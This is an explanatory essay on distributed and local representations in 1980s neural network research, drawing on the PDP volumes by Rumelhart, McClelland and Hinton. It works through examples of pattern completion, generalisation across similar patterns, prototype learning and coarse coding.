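# Distributed representations in 1980s neural networks, and what deep learning took from them

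## Local and distributed codes, and the group behind the 1986 volumes

In a distributed representation, a neural network encodes each thing, such as a word, an animal or a position in space, as a pattern of activity over many simple computing elements, and each element takes part in the patterns of many things. A local representation instead sets aside one element for each thing. Researchers in psychology and computer science argued over the two schemes through the 1980s. The fullest case for the distributed one came in 1986 in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), a two-volume book edited by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland. Today's language models encode words as distributed patterns.

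### Units, weights and patterns

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, built all their models from the same few parts. A unit is a simple element, a caricature of a neuron, that receives signals from its neighbours, works out an activity level and passes a signal on. A weight is a number on the connection from one unit to another. A positive weight means that the first unit excites the second, a negative weight means that it inhibits the second, and a weight of zero amounts to no connection at all. The total input xⱼ to unit j is the output yᵢ of each sending unit, multiplied by the weight wⱼᵢ of its connection and summed over all the senders:

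xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ

The unit then computes its activity from this total. In the simplest units, the activity equals the total. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1986) used units that map the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)).

Input units receive signals from outside the network, and output units send signals out of it. Hidden units do neither, so the task does not determine what they should represent. Many networks arrange their units in layers, with any number of hidden layers between input and output, and activity passes from input to output one layer at a time. Other networks in the 1986 book let signals run in both directions until the activity settles into a stable pattern. Both kinds work without a central controller and store their knowledge in their weights. The activity levels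 of all the units at a given moment form the network's activity pattern, which Rumelhart and McClelland took to be what the network represents at that moment.

A toy network from their first chapter shows how weights can hold knowledge. Four units represent the sight of an object and four represent its smell. Every sight unit connects to every smell unit, which makes sixteen weights. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). Each weight is a quarter of the product of the activities of the two units it connects. The first smell unit therefore has the weights −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25, and the sight of the rose gives it a total input of −1, the correct value. The other three smell units also receive the correct values, though no unit stands for "rose".

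The same sixteen connections can also hold a grilled steak, with the sight (−1, +1, −1, +1) and the smell (−1, +1, +1, −1). Adding the steak's weights, calculated by the same rule, to the corresponding weights for the rose gives a combined set that still produces the right smell for each sight. This works without error only because the two sight patterns are unrelated, meaning that the products of their corresponding elements sum to zero. None of the connections now belongs to the rose alone. When the rose's pattern is not active, it exists nowhere in the network, and the weights only make it possible to produce the pattern again.

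### Four animals in two codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the standard definitions in *Distributed Representations*, the third chapter of the book. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities.

| Animal | Local code: one unit each | Distributed code: units for ape, cat family, large |
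|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| House cat | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Tiger | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 |

In the local code any two animals differ in exactly two units, so the chimpanzee is no nearer to the gorilla than to the tiger. In the distributed code the chimpanzee differs from the gorilla in one unit and from the tiger in all three. The four animals could be distinguished without the cat-family unit, but the house cat would then have every unit off, which is also the network's pattern when no animal is present.

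The codes differ in whether items share units, not in how many units are active. The chimpanzee's distributed pattern has only one unit on, but that unit is also on for the gorilla, so an observer needs the state of the third unit to know which ape it is. A network with a local code can have many units active at once. In 1981 McClelland built a model of two fictional street gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, with 27 members between them. Each member has his own unit, with two-way connections to units for his name, gang, age, schooling, marital status and occupation. Activating the name "Lance" turns on Lance's own unit, and then the units for everything the model holds about him. Hinton and colleagues admitted that it is hard to draw a clean line between such a model and a distributed one. In their account, the local network has a "handle", one particular unit that is easy to attach a name to,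 which lets the person who built the network know what its parts stand for.

The 1986 authors were less settled about what a single unit in a distributed pattern means. In the third chapter each unit stands for a "microfeature", a small property of the item. The second chapter likewise describes the units as small and feature-like, and locates the meaning in the pattern as a whole. In the first chapter, however, the units may correspond to primitive concepts "or they may have no particular meaning as individuals". Hinton offered a way round the question in his conference paper of the same year. Instead of claiming that a unit means "old", one can list the people for whom it is active. A unit is then a way of dividing all the items into two sets, and a good code is one whose divisions help to express the regularities of the subject. By that test the third unit in the table means "gorilla or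 tiger", and "large" is just a convenient label for the pair. (Hinton noted that units with intermediate activity levels give borderline cases, so the clear-cut sets are an idealisation.)

### Two theories of meaning

Hinton opened the same paper by tying each code to a theory of what concepts are. In the structuralist theory, a concept has no inner essence and is defined by its relations to other concepts. The natural network for this theory has one unit, with no internal structure, for each concept, and represents the relations as connections between units. In the componential theory, a concept is a set of features. The natural network for this theory has one unit per feature, with weights that make each concept a stable pattern of activity over the whole network. Given enough of a concept's features, the network fills in the rest.

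Hinton's later *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* shows why he leaned towards features. He granted that a code with one neuron per thing is easy to understand, program by hand and learn. But he asked whether such a code would have a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen and, if so, whether that neuron was set aside in advance or created on the spot. A code with separate units for size, colour and make does not need a neuron for each combination.

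But he did not think features were enough. He wrote that componential theories deal mainly with similarities and pairwise associations, and explain little about structured reasoning. A set of features for John, Mary and hitting does not record who hit whom. To solve this, he proposed in 1986 to give each role in a proposition, such as the agent, its own group of units.

Theory and code are also less closely matched than they first appear. Hinton called the two networks the natural implementations of the two theories, but the pairing isn't necessary. McClelland's gang model has a local code, with one unit per person, yet its account of meaning is componential because a list of properties defines each person.

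### Where the ideas came from

Both local and distributed codes had a literature by 1986. The literature on local codes included the semantic network, which Ross Quillian proposed in 1968. It is a diagram of memory in which each concept is a node and labelled links join it to others. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), part of the attraction was that semantic networks encode information economically. In Quillian's theory, activation also spreads from a concept to its neighbours, which gave theorists a way to explain how thinking of one thing brings related things to mind. Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus extended the theory in 1975.

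In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the British vision scientist Horace Barlow drew on physiology to set out five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to perception. One holds that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Hinton cited Barlow for the extreme localist view that one neuron represents each concept. This view is a little stronger than the dogma, since the fewest possible neurons may still be several.

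Distributed codes were the older idea. In 1950 the psychologist Karl Lashley, after a long search for where the brain stores a memory, insisted that "there are no special cells reserved for special memories". Rumelhart and McClelland thought him too radical and too vague, but credited him with the essence of the idea. They took more from people who built working models. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins published an associative memory, a store that returns one pattern when given another. Hinton cited it as a precedent for treating a concept as a pattern over a whole network. Willshaw later analysed the mathematics of such codes, and James Anderson applied them to human concept learning through the 1970s.

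Hinton and Anderson collected this work in 1981 in *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a book that came out of the first of a series of annual workshops. Rumelhart and McClelland described their own volumes as its descendant. Hinton's contribution was "Implementing semantic networks in parallel hardware" (Hinton, 2024, *Curriculum Vitae*). It aimed to run the localists' diagrams on distributed machinery, and that aim carried over into the 1986 chapter.

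### The PDP group

Hinton came to the University of California, San Diego, as a visiting scholar in 1978, while Rumelhart and McClelland were working there on a model of how people read words. That model is local, with a unit for each word and a unit for each letter in each position. The partnership behind the best-known defence of distributed codes therefore began with a local network.

In December 1981 the three agreed to write a book on network models. They expected it to take about six months, but it took four years. In January 1982 they gathered colleagues into a discussion group, which met twice a week for half a year. The group first chose a name. It wanted to describe general processing systems, and "associative memory" suggested only memories, so it settled on "parallel distributed processing". After those six months Hinton left for Carnegie Mellon University, and McClelland left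 for MIT and later Carnegie Mellon. Hinton also stepped down as an organiser to have more time for the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly behaving units that he was developing with Terrence Sejnowski.

Sixteen people contributed chapters. Most had ties to the Institute for Cognitive Science in San Diego, including its founder and director, Donald Norman. The contributors had trained in physics, mathematics, neuroscience, molecular biology, computer science and psychology. One was Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, from the nearby Salk Institute. The main funders were the System Development Foundation, which also paid for computing, and the US Office of Naval Research. The editors wrote primarily for cognitive psychologists, to whom they wanted to offer an alternative to the models of the previous decade, and secondarily for computer scientists and neuroscientists.

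The two volumes contain 26 chapters. The first, *Foundations*, covers the general outlook, then the learning methods, then the mathematics. The learning methods include back-propagation, which adjusts every weight to reduce the network's error. The second volume applies the approach to speech, reading, memory, the past tenses of English verbs and sentence understanding, and then turns to the brain. Jerome Feldman of the University of Rochester, who co-edited the volumes' series with Rumelhart, favoured dedicated units over the project's distributed codes.

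The chapter on distributed representations grew out of a technical report that Hinton wrote in 1984. Both texts describe choosing the patterns as a hard problem, because an item's pattern determines which other items it resembles. A forum thread, *Distributed Representations (1984) by Hinton*, quotes the report's next sentence: "This learning problem is not addressed here." In the 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues could instead refer readers to the learning chapters of the same book.

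### What the chapter did not claim

Before making their case for distributed codes, Hinton and colleagues wrote that every scheme has good and bad points, and conceded that distributed codes make it much harder to store a large set of arbitrary associations for a short time. They did not see this purely as a defect, because they thought the best psychological evidence for distributed codes was how closely the codes' strengths and weaknesses match those of the human mind.

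They also saw distributed codes as one way to implement semantic networks and production systems, which are collections of if–then rules, in a parallel network, and warned against treating the codes as rivals to these more abstract schemes. The book's opening chapter compares this to physics, where studying subatomic particles does not mean denying that atoms interact.

The authors qualified this concession. A network with distributed codes can find a memory from a fragment of its content, generalise from one item to similar ones and pick the rule that best fits a situation, all without special machinery. Theorists who work with rules or diagrams can therefore treat these abilities as basic operations, which would otherwise look like "an appeal to magic". But the network also does things that rules and diagrams do not capture neatly, such as applying many partly fitting rules at once, each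 to the degree that it is relevant. The authors concluded that rules and diagrams may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. They were therefore claiming more than "mere implementation", though they left open how much of the older theories would survive.

The other misunderstanding was that distributed codes conflict with the ample neurological evidence that different brain regions do different jobs. Hinton and colleagues replied that a network needs separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that the distributed patterns lie inside each module. Two different images are then alternative patterns over the same units. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

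The four animals show why the modules are necessary. If a single group of three units represents a chimpanzee and a tiger at the same time, the chimpanzee turns on the first unit and the tiger turns on the other two, so all three are active. A gorilla and a house cat together also turn on all three, so the two pairs produce the same pattern. With one group of units for the animal that chases and another for the animal that flees, each group holds a single pattern and the pairs can be told apart. The animals still have distributed codes, and only the roles are tied to particular groups.

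## How similar patterns share what is learned

All the animals that one group of units can represent use the same weights, so learning about one can change how the network responds to the others. Hinton and colleagues based much of their case for distributed codes on this fact. It explains why such a network can recall a whole item from a fragment, why a fact about one item carries over to similar ones, and why learning one thing can damage the memory of another.

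### Recall as pattern completion

A conventional computer stores each item at an address, and a program needs that address to fetch the item. People can recall an item from its content instead. The clues "actor", "intelligent" and "politician" make many people think of the same person, even if one of the clues is wrong. A program can calculate an address from such clues only if they contain no errors and the programmer knows in advance which combinations will come up. Otherwise it has to search for the item that best fits the clues, and it can't speed up the search by discarding every item that fails one clue, because that clue may be wrong.

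In a distributed network, the clues turn on some units of a pattern and the weights turn on the rest. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, demonstrated this with eight units, each connected to the other seven. Unit j receives an external input eⱼ from outside the group and an internal input xⱼ, the weighted sum of the other units' activities. The group runs until its activities stop changing. Then a learning method known as the delta rule adjusts every weight:

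δⱼ = eⱼ − xⱼ

Δwⱼᵢ = S δⱼ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the activity of the sending unit and S is a small constant. The rule strengthens the weights from units with positive activity when the other units supply too little input to unit j, and weakens those weights when the other units supply too much. Learning stops once this internal input matches the external input, and the internal input can then replace an external input that is missing.

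McClelland and Rumelhart presented the pattern (+ − + − + + − −) ten times to a group of eight units, then presented only its first four values. The four units that received these values settled at a strength of 0.6. The other four received no outside input but still settled at 0.4, with the correct signs. When McClelland and Rumelhart presented the full pattern with the last sign reversed, input from the other units almost cancelled the error, and the last unit settled at +0.1. The same 56 weights could also learn a second, unrelated pattern without weakening the response to the first.

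As with the rose and the steak, neither pattern exists anywhere in the network while it is inactive. Hinton and colleagues concluded from this that a network can recall something it never learned. They treated each weight as a weak rule of inference, such as "if this microfeature is present, that one probably is too". A stable pattern breaks these rules less than any similar pattern does. Learning an item changes the rules until its pattern becomes stable, but the rules for several stored patterns can happen to make a new pattern stable too. Hinton and colleagues called such a pattern a confabulation, and thought that the person recalling it might be unable to tell it from a real memory. They also thought that human recall does not sharply separate the two, as the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had argued in 1932.

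They admitted that making a network settle on the best fit is harder than imagining it. For a guarantee, they turned to networks whose units behave randomly. Such a network is more likely to produce an item the better that item fits the clues.

### Apes and onions

To store a new item without wiping out old ones, a distributed network changes many weights slightly. The changes all help the new pattern, so their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel. For a similar pattern they do not cancel, so some of the learning carries over, which Hinton and colleagues considered one of the main strengths of distributed representations. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably raise their estimate of the chance that gorillas do too. If the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not, the estimate for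 gorillas falls, though it may stay above its starting point.

Hinton and colleagues put no numbers on this example, so the ones here are only an illustration. Each ape has four active units, two shared by all apes and two of its own. One output unit adds up the weights from the active units, and an output of 1 means "likes onions". All weights start at 0, and after each lesson the weight from every active unit changes by a tenth of the error. In the first lesson on chimpanzees, the output is 0 but should be 1, so the four weights rise to 0.1 and the output becomes 0.4. In the second lesson, the error is 0.6, so the weights rise to 0.16 and the output to 0.64. With repetition, each weight approaches 1/4 and the output approaches 1.

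The network has learned nothing about the gorilla, but the gorilla's pattern includes two of these four units, so its output is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The table shows the results of adding more apes to the training set and cycling through all the facts until the network gets them right.

| Facts taught | Weight of each shared unit | Weight of each chimpanzee-only unit | Output for gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|
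| Chimpanzee 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chimpanzee 1, gibbon 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chimpanzee 1, gibbon 0, orangutan 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Chimpanzee 1, gibbon 1, orangutan 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

In this network, the gorilla's output always equals the number of apes that like onions divided by the number of apes taught plus one. With a local code of one unit per ape, the gorilla's output would stay at 0 in every row because no lesson would change its weight.

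The weights also show the fact moving from the shared units to the chimpanzee's own as counterexamples come in. Hinton and colleagues described it as ending up only in the part of the pattern that sets chimpanzees apart. But in the small network, a quarter of the chimpanzee's output still comes through the shared units after three apes, and only more apes that dislike onions would reduce that share.

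Repetition matters too, because the chimpanzee's output falls from 1 to 3/4 if the network learns about gibbons without going back over chimpanzees. This is a mild case of the forgetting that critics later objected to in such networks. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that generalisation and interference are the same effect, called interference when the items are unrelated. Giving the animals entirely unrelated patterns would prevent interference, but then learning about chimpanzees would teach the network nothing about gorillas.

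### Kinds as parts of patterns

The two shared units represent the category "ape". The network needs no separate unit for the category and no labelled link from chimpanzee to ape, because the pattern for a chimpanzee contains the pattern for an ape. A bonobo, new to the network, would turn on the same two units, so the network would apply to it whatever it has learned about apes in general. The network can also represent exceptions. In the third row of the table, the shared units still add 1/4 to the gibbon's output, but the gibbon's own two units cancel this by subtracting 1/4.

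Hinton and colleagues extended the scheme to cover the more general categories that most categories belong to. The units for "ape" can contain a smaller set that all animals share, and the more general the category, the fewer units it needs. Categories can also overlap instead of forming a single tree. One set of units may be common to all apes and a different, overlapping set common to all pets, so the pattern for a pet chimpanzee contains both sets and inherits from both categories.

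Nothing in the scheme determines in advance which facts should spread to similar patterns. Suppose a second output unit means "is called a chimpanzee". After training on the chimpanzee alone, the gorilla's output on that unit would also be 1/2, by the same arithmetic. The network needs further training to learn that a name applies to only one species, while a diet may apply to several.

### New concepts without new units

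To learn a new concept, a network with a local code needs a way to detect that the concept is new and a spare unit with connections to the right places. Hinton and colleagues assumed that after early development the brain learns by changing existing connections, not by growing new ones. They calculated that in a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, a given unit has a 1 in 100 chance of connecting to any particular other unit and a one in a trillion chance of connecting to six particular ones. The chance that any unit in the network connects to all six is therefore one in a million.

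The result depends heavily on the concept needing six particular connections. Under the same assumptions, there would be one suitable unit on average for a concept that needs three, and a hundred for a concept that needs two. So the argument applies mainly to concepts with many parts.

Scott Fahlman and Jerome Feldman, who favoured local codes, responded by proposing to link concept units through layers of intermediate units, because there are far more indirect routes than connections. With the figures above, each unit has a hundred million two-step routes, or about a hundred to every other unit in the network. Hinton and colleagues accepted that this would work but thought it wasteful, because each link between two concepts would use up several intermediate units and leave all but one of each intermediate unit's outgoing connections idle.

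A network with a distributed code adds a concept by changing its weights until a new pattern becomes stable. This can happen gradually, and one pattern can slowly split into two similar ones. A network with a local code would have to copy a unit and all its connections to split a concept in two.

Choosing the new pattern is hard. A random pattern would be a poor choice because its active units would have the wrong effects on the rest of the network, and correcting them would take large weight changes that damage other knowledge. The authors wrote that the new pattern should ideally be the one that requires the smallest changes, but they left finding it to the learning methods described in the book.

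The gorilla's 1/2 came from letting the apes share two units out of four. Sharing three units would have made it 3/4, and sharing one would have made it 1/4. Error correction can adjust how a similarity affects the network's output, but in this example the person who assigned the patterns decided how similar the apes were.

### One set of weights for the typical dog and for Rover

Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether memory stores abstractions or individual experiences. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele had people study distorted versions of a prototype, a central example they never saw. In some conditions they later classified the prototype more accurately than the versions they had studied, which suggested that memory keeps a kind of average. Later experiments found strong effects of particular experiences, and some theorists concluded that memory keeps each one separately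 and combines them only at recall. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed a third account, in which each experience makes small changes to the same weights, so the traces merge as the network stores them.

They tested this with 24 units, 16 for what an animal looks like and 8 for its name. The learning rule was the one from the eight-unit demonstration, except that each weight change decayed to a small remainder before the next experience, which gave recent events extra influence. In the first simulation, a little boy sees fifty dogs once each, all with different names. Each dog is a copy of one prototype in which every value has a 0.2 chance of changing sign, so about three values change per dog. Afterwards the network could complete the prototype, which it had never received, and responded to it more strongly than to any distorted version. It linked no name to the prototype. Hinton and colleagues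 would call this typical dog a confabulation, though it is useful.

The second simulation used a dog, a cat and a bagel. The appearance patterns for the dog and the cat had a correlation of 0.5, and the bagel's was unrelated to both. After fifty slightly distorted examples of each, the network could recall each appearance from its name and each name from its appearance, with the correct sign for every unit. It also learned the three categories from examples without names. However, when given a fragment that the dog and the cat had in common, it produced a blend of the two.

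In the third simulation, the boy knew two dogs, Rover and Fido, and also met other dogs in the park that his father called "dog". Rover's appearance differed from the prototype dog's in only one value out of sixteen. The name "Rover" still retrieved Rover's appearance, and "dog" retrieved the prototype's. The delta rule made this possible by giving strong weights to the one value that differed.

McClelland and Rumelhart then compared their network with people, using experiments by Bruce Whittlesea. Volunteers copied out five-letter strings and later tried to identify the letters in strings that were flashed briefly. One group studied strings that differed from a prototype by one letter. Their chance of identifying each letter rose by 0.27 for the strings they had studied, by 0.16 for new strings just as close to the prototype, and by 0.03 for strings that differed from it in all five letters.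 The corresponding changes for a network of 20 units were 0.24, 0.15 and −0.05. When the studied strings differed from the prototype by two letters, the volunteers improved by 0.23 on the studied strings and by 0.19 on new strings closer to the prototype, while the network improved by 0.29 and 0.21.

The simulation reproduced the direction of every difference Whittlesea had found within an experiment. But McClelland and Rumelhart had doubled the network's scores to make them comparable with the human ones, so the order of the results is better evidence than their size. They also used one prototype where Whittlesea had used two. In a version that Whittlesea did not run, with studied strings one letter away from the prototype, the network did better on the prototype (0.28) than on the studied strings (0.24), much as Posner and Keele's volunteers had. Whether the average or the examples dominate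 therefore depends on how many examples there are and how far they lie from the prototype, and one learning rule produces both outcomes.

The network also reproduced an effect that is hard to explain with theories that give each word a single detector. People recognise a word more easily if they have recently met it, but the benefit shrinks if the word was spoken the first time and printed the second, or if the speaker changes. In the simulation, too, an earlier pattern helped more if it was identical than if it was only similar.

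None of this ruled out separate storage. McClelland and Rumelhart conceded that a theory with separate traces would make the same predictions in most of their simulations. They thought the delta rule set their model apart, because a network that learns from its errors learns less from an event it already predicts well. They linked this to the finding that people learn more when practice is spread over time, which lets them forget a little between sessions. That finding supports learning from error but does not show that traces merge.

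McClelland and Rumelhart also acknowledged that the delta rule can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if a weighted sum of the other units' activities predicts the external input to each unit. In 1981 Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel had found that people can learn categories that no weighted sum of separate features can define. In one experiment, their volunteers learned such a category more easily than one that a weighted sum could define. The model can match this if its units respond to combinations of features, but McClelland and Rumelhart called their way of choosing patterns that encode these combinations "rather ad hoc". They listed taking that choice away from the modeller among the main tasks ahead.

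### The local alternative

A local network can also generalise if activation can spread between its units. Suppose the gorilla's unit turns on the chimpanzee's unit at half strength. Once the network has learned, through repeated training, that chimpanzees like onions, its output for the gorilla is 1/2, as in the distributed network. In both cases someone has to build in the similarity, through either the strength of a link or the number of shared units.

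The similarity can also come from the facts themselves. *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics* (McClelland, 1981) showed this with a model of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. The units for gang members inhibit one another directly, but excite one another only through the units for the properties they share. When McClelland activated the unit for "Jets", the units for "in his 20s", "junior high school" and "single" each settled at about 0.66. Each of these properties belongs to nine of the fifteen Jets, but no Jet has all three. The units for the three occupations, which are evenly spread among the Jets, settled at about 0.33. No unit or weight in the network stores a description of the typical Jet.

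The model also fills in missing information. McClelland cut the link between Lance and "burglar" and then activated Lance's name. Lance's other properties partly activated John, Jim and George, who resemble him and are all burglars, and the activation of "burglar" rose to 0.64. Raising the strength of inhibition between members from 0.03 to 0.05 stopped the others from filling in Lance's occupation, which is useful when one wants only what is known about him.

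In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton valued such a model because it can make generalisations on demand that nobody had planned, such as what people in their 20s with a junior high school education tend to do for a living. They regarded it as a stepping stone towards models with distributed codes, and as a special case in which each pattern has its own unit. They moved on mainly because the distributed models came with simple rules for learning the weights from examples, whereas McClelland had set up the links of the gang model from a table.

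Hinton and colleagues found it hard to separate local and distributed representations cleanly because the two overlap. In the gang model, for instance, the pattern over the property units depends on a large number of members at once. They also questioned the usual advantage of local codes, that the builder can see what each unit does. They argued that this understanding can be an illusion if the result depends on the whole pattern of influences.

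The argument resumed in 2000, when Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, defended local codes with a general model that, in his account, has many of the properties of fully distributed ones. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) replied that wherever such a model generalises, distributed representations are involved. Part of this dispute is over definitions. Page counted a model as localist if it had local codes, even if it also had distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, required only that some unit respond most strongly to each familiar item. Such a unit may also respond to similar items. A unit for one's great-aunt will be fairly active at the sight of a grandmother who looks like her, and much less active at the sight of a burly wrestler. For Page the unit still stands for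 the great-aunt, because she activates it most. But the partial activity of many such units forms overlapping patterns for similar people, and this overlap allows a fact about one of them to carry over to another.

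## How many units a distributed code needs

Facts learned about the chimpanzee carried over to the gorilla because the two apes shared units. Sharing also changes how many units a network needs. If each unit helps to represent many things, a network should represent more things, or represent them more precisely, than a network of the same size that reserves a unit for each. Hinton and colleagues worked out when this holds, first for the position of a dot on a surface, where the geometry is simple, and then for getting from a word's spelling to its meaning, the task that seems least suited to shared units.

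### Two dots and the binding problem

Suppose a network has to represent where a dot lies on a square. One option is to divide the units into an X group and a Y group. Each X unit covers a narrow vertical strip of the square, each Y unit covers a narrow horizontal strip, and a dot turns on one unit in each group. With 50 units in each group, the network can distinguish 50 positions from left to right and 50 from top to bottom.

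The scheme fails when there are two dots. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on the units for x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) turn on the same four units, so the pattern doesn't show which x goes with which y. This is the binding problem, which also made a chimpanzee with a tiger look like a gorilla with a house cat. The number of possible pairings grows quickly, from six with three x values and three y values to more than three million with ten of each. A conventional computer avoids the problem by storing the two coordinates of each dot side by side in memory.

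The X and Y groups cause trouble even with a single dot. Suppose a response unit should turn on for a dot at (x₁, y₁) or at (x₂, y₂), but not for one at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). Let a₁ and a₂ be the weights from the two X units, b₁ and b₂ the weights from the two Y units, and θ the total input at which the response unit turns on. The wanted responses require

a₁ + b₁ > θ and a₂ + b₂ > θ

so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. Preventing the unwanted responses requires

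a₁ + b₂ ≤ θ and a₂ + b₁ ≤ θ

so the same four weights must add up to no more than 2θ. No set of weights does both. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, the classic example of a task that separate features cannot solve, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert discussed in 1969.

A network can avoid both difficulties with conjunctive units, which turn on only for a combination of features. The simplest scheme divides the square into small zones and reserves one unit for each. Two dots then turn on two units, each standing for a particular x together with a particular y, and the response unit can have a strong weight from each zone that should trigger it.

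But this is a local code, and it needs many units to be accurate. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of different codes a network produces as a dot moves a standard distance. A hundred units arranged as a 10 × 10 grid give only 10 codes along a line across the square, compared with 50 for the X and Y groups. In a space of k dimensions, the accuracy of a grid grows only as the k-th root of the number of units. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of the end of an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe. A million units with one zone each would distinguish ten values of each number.

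### Larger zones, finer positions

The grid is inefficient because its units are hardly ever on. A unit that is on with probability p conveys, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This comes to 1 bit for a unit that is on half the time. With one dot on the 10 × 10 grid, each unit is on 1% of the time and conveys 0.08 bits, so all hundred together cannot convey more than about 8 bits.

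Units are active more often if their zones are larger and overlap, an approach Hinton and colleagues called coarse coding. Their version uses n circular zones of radius r, with centres scattered at random. As a dot moves along a straight line, its code changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within r of it and crosses each zone's edge twice, so the number of codes along the line is about twice the number of zones it passes through.

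In a square with sides of length 1, ignoring the edges, those centres fall in a strip of width 2r. The strip contains about 2rn of them, so the line produces about 4nr codes. For 100 zones of radius 0.1, this gives 40 codes, four times as many as a grid of 100 units. A grid would need 1,600 units to produce 40 codes. Doubling the radius to 0.2 would give 80 codes from the same 100 units.

The formula slightly overcounts, because a dot that enters and leaves a zone without crossing another zone's edge in between returns to its earlier code. This is rare at this density, since the path inside a zone crosses about six other edges on average. Random scattering also leaves about 4% of the square outside every zone, even though a point lies in about three zones on average.

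Hinton and colleagues called the intuition that larger zones make a code sloppier "entirely wrong". One active unit does locate the dot less precisely, to within 3% of the square instead of a grid unit's 1%. But the combination of active and inactive units locates it much more precisely, because the hundred circles cut the square into more than a thousand regions, nearly all with their own combination. For a single dot, the coarse code is still a little less accurate than the X and Y groups (40 codes against 50). Unlike them, it does not mix up two well-separated dots, because every zone covers an x and a y together.

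The gain is greater in more dimensions. The zones that matter are those with centres inside a cylinder of radius r around the line, and the cross-section of that cylinder grows as r to the power k − 1. The accuracy a therefore follows the rule

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

In six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so the radius makes no difference. Accuracy also rises in direct proportion to the number of units, rather than to its k-th root, where k is the number of dimensions.

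Cells in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often have large receptive fields, meaning that they respond to the feature anywhere in a large part of the visual field. Hinton and colleagues speculated that these large fields may help to pinpoint where the feature is. Researchers had often seen them instead as a first step towards recognising an object wherever it appears.

### Where coarse coding fails

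Two dots that lie close together turn on many of the same units, so several arrangements of dots can produce the same pattern. With zones of radius 0.1, dots more than 0.2 apart avoid this problem, because no zone can contain both. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a zone's diameter should be about the same as the typical spacing between features present at once. Coarse coding can therefore locate an isolated feature precisely but separates neighbours badly. Units that count the features in their zones, instead of just turning on, can handle a few close neighbours but not many. If the features are so dense that the units of a local code are already on about half the time, coarse coding can only make things worse.

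The code also has to be useful to the rest of the network. Two nearby positions share most of their units, so, like the two apes, they tend to have similar effects. Coarse coding therefore works when a position needs an effect close to the average of what its neighbours need. It works for moving the eyes towards a dot, but not for deciding whether the dot lies on a black or a white square of a fine chessboard if the zones are larger than the squares. "Distributed Representations" argues that nearly all spatial tasks meet this condition at a fine enough scale, and that the scale at which it fails sets the upper limit on the size of a zone.

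Another difficulty they listed was that the coarseness tends to increase when one coarse code drives another. They thought a network would probably need inhibition between the units of each code to counteract this, but left the problem to further research.

Their derivation also assumes units without noise. Real neurons respond with varying strength, and the same stimulus does not always produce the same response. In 1999, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's partner on the Boltzmann machine, asked how the width of a neuron's tuning affects accuracy under more realistic assumptions. They used Fisher information, a statistical quantity that limits how precisely any method can recover a value from noisy responses, and found that it changes with the tuning width σ and the number of dimensions D as

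σᴰ⁻²

Two opposing effects produce this exponent. Wider tuning means that more neurons respond to any given stimulus, and their number grows as σᴰ. But each neuron's response then changes more gradually with the stimulus, so the information from each one falls as 1/σ². Narrow tuning is therefore better in one dimension, width makes no difference in two, and wide tuning is better in three or more. In six dimensions, doubling the width multiplies the Fisher information by 16. The smallest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so it falls by a factor of 4. Hinton and colleagues also described a gain from wider tuning, but their factor of 32 is much larger.

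Even this rule depends on the noise. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, showed that the common belief that sharper tuning improves a code up to a certain point relied on faulty technical analysis or improper assumptions about noise. They concluded that nobody can say in general whether narrow or wide tuning is better, because that depends on how noise is correlated across neurons.

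### Units for sets of things

The same idea applies to words and animals, which do not lie on a continuous surface, if sets of items take the place of zones. Each unit then stands for a set, and the network identifies an item as the one that belongs to the sets of all the active units. Hinton and colleagues added that the sets should be chosen so that belonging to one implies something about belonging to others, because a weight can then capture the implication.

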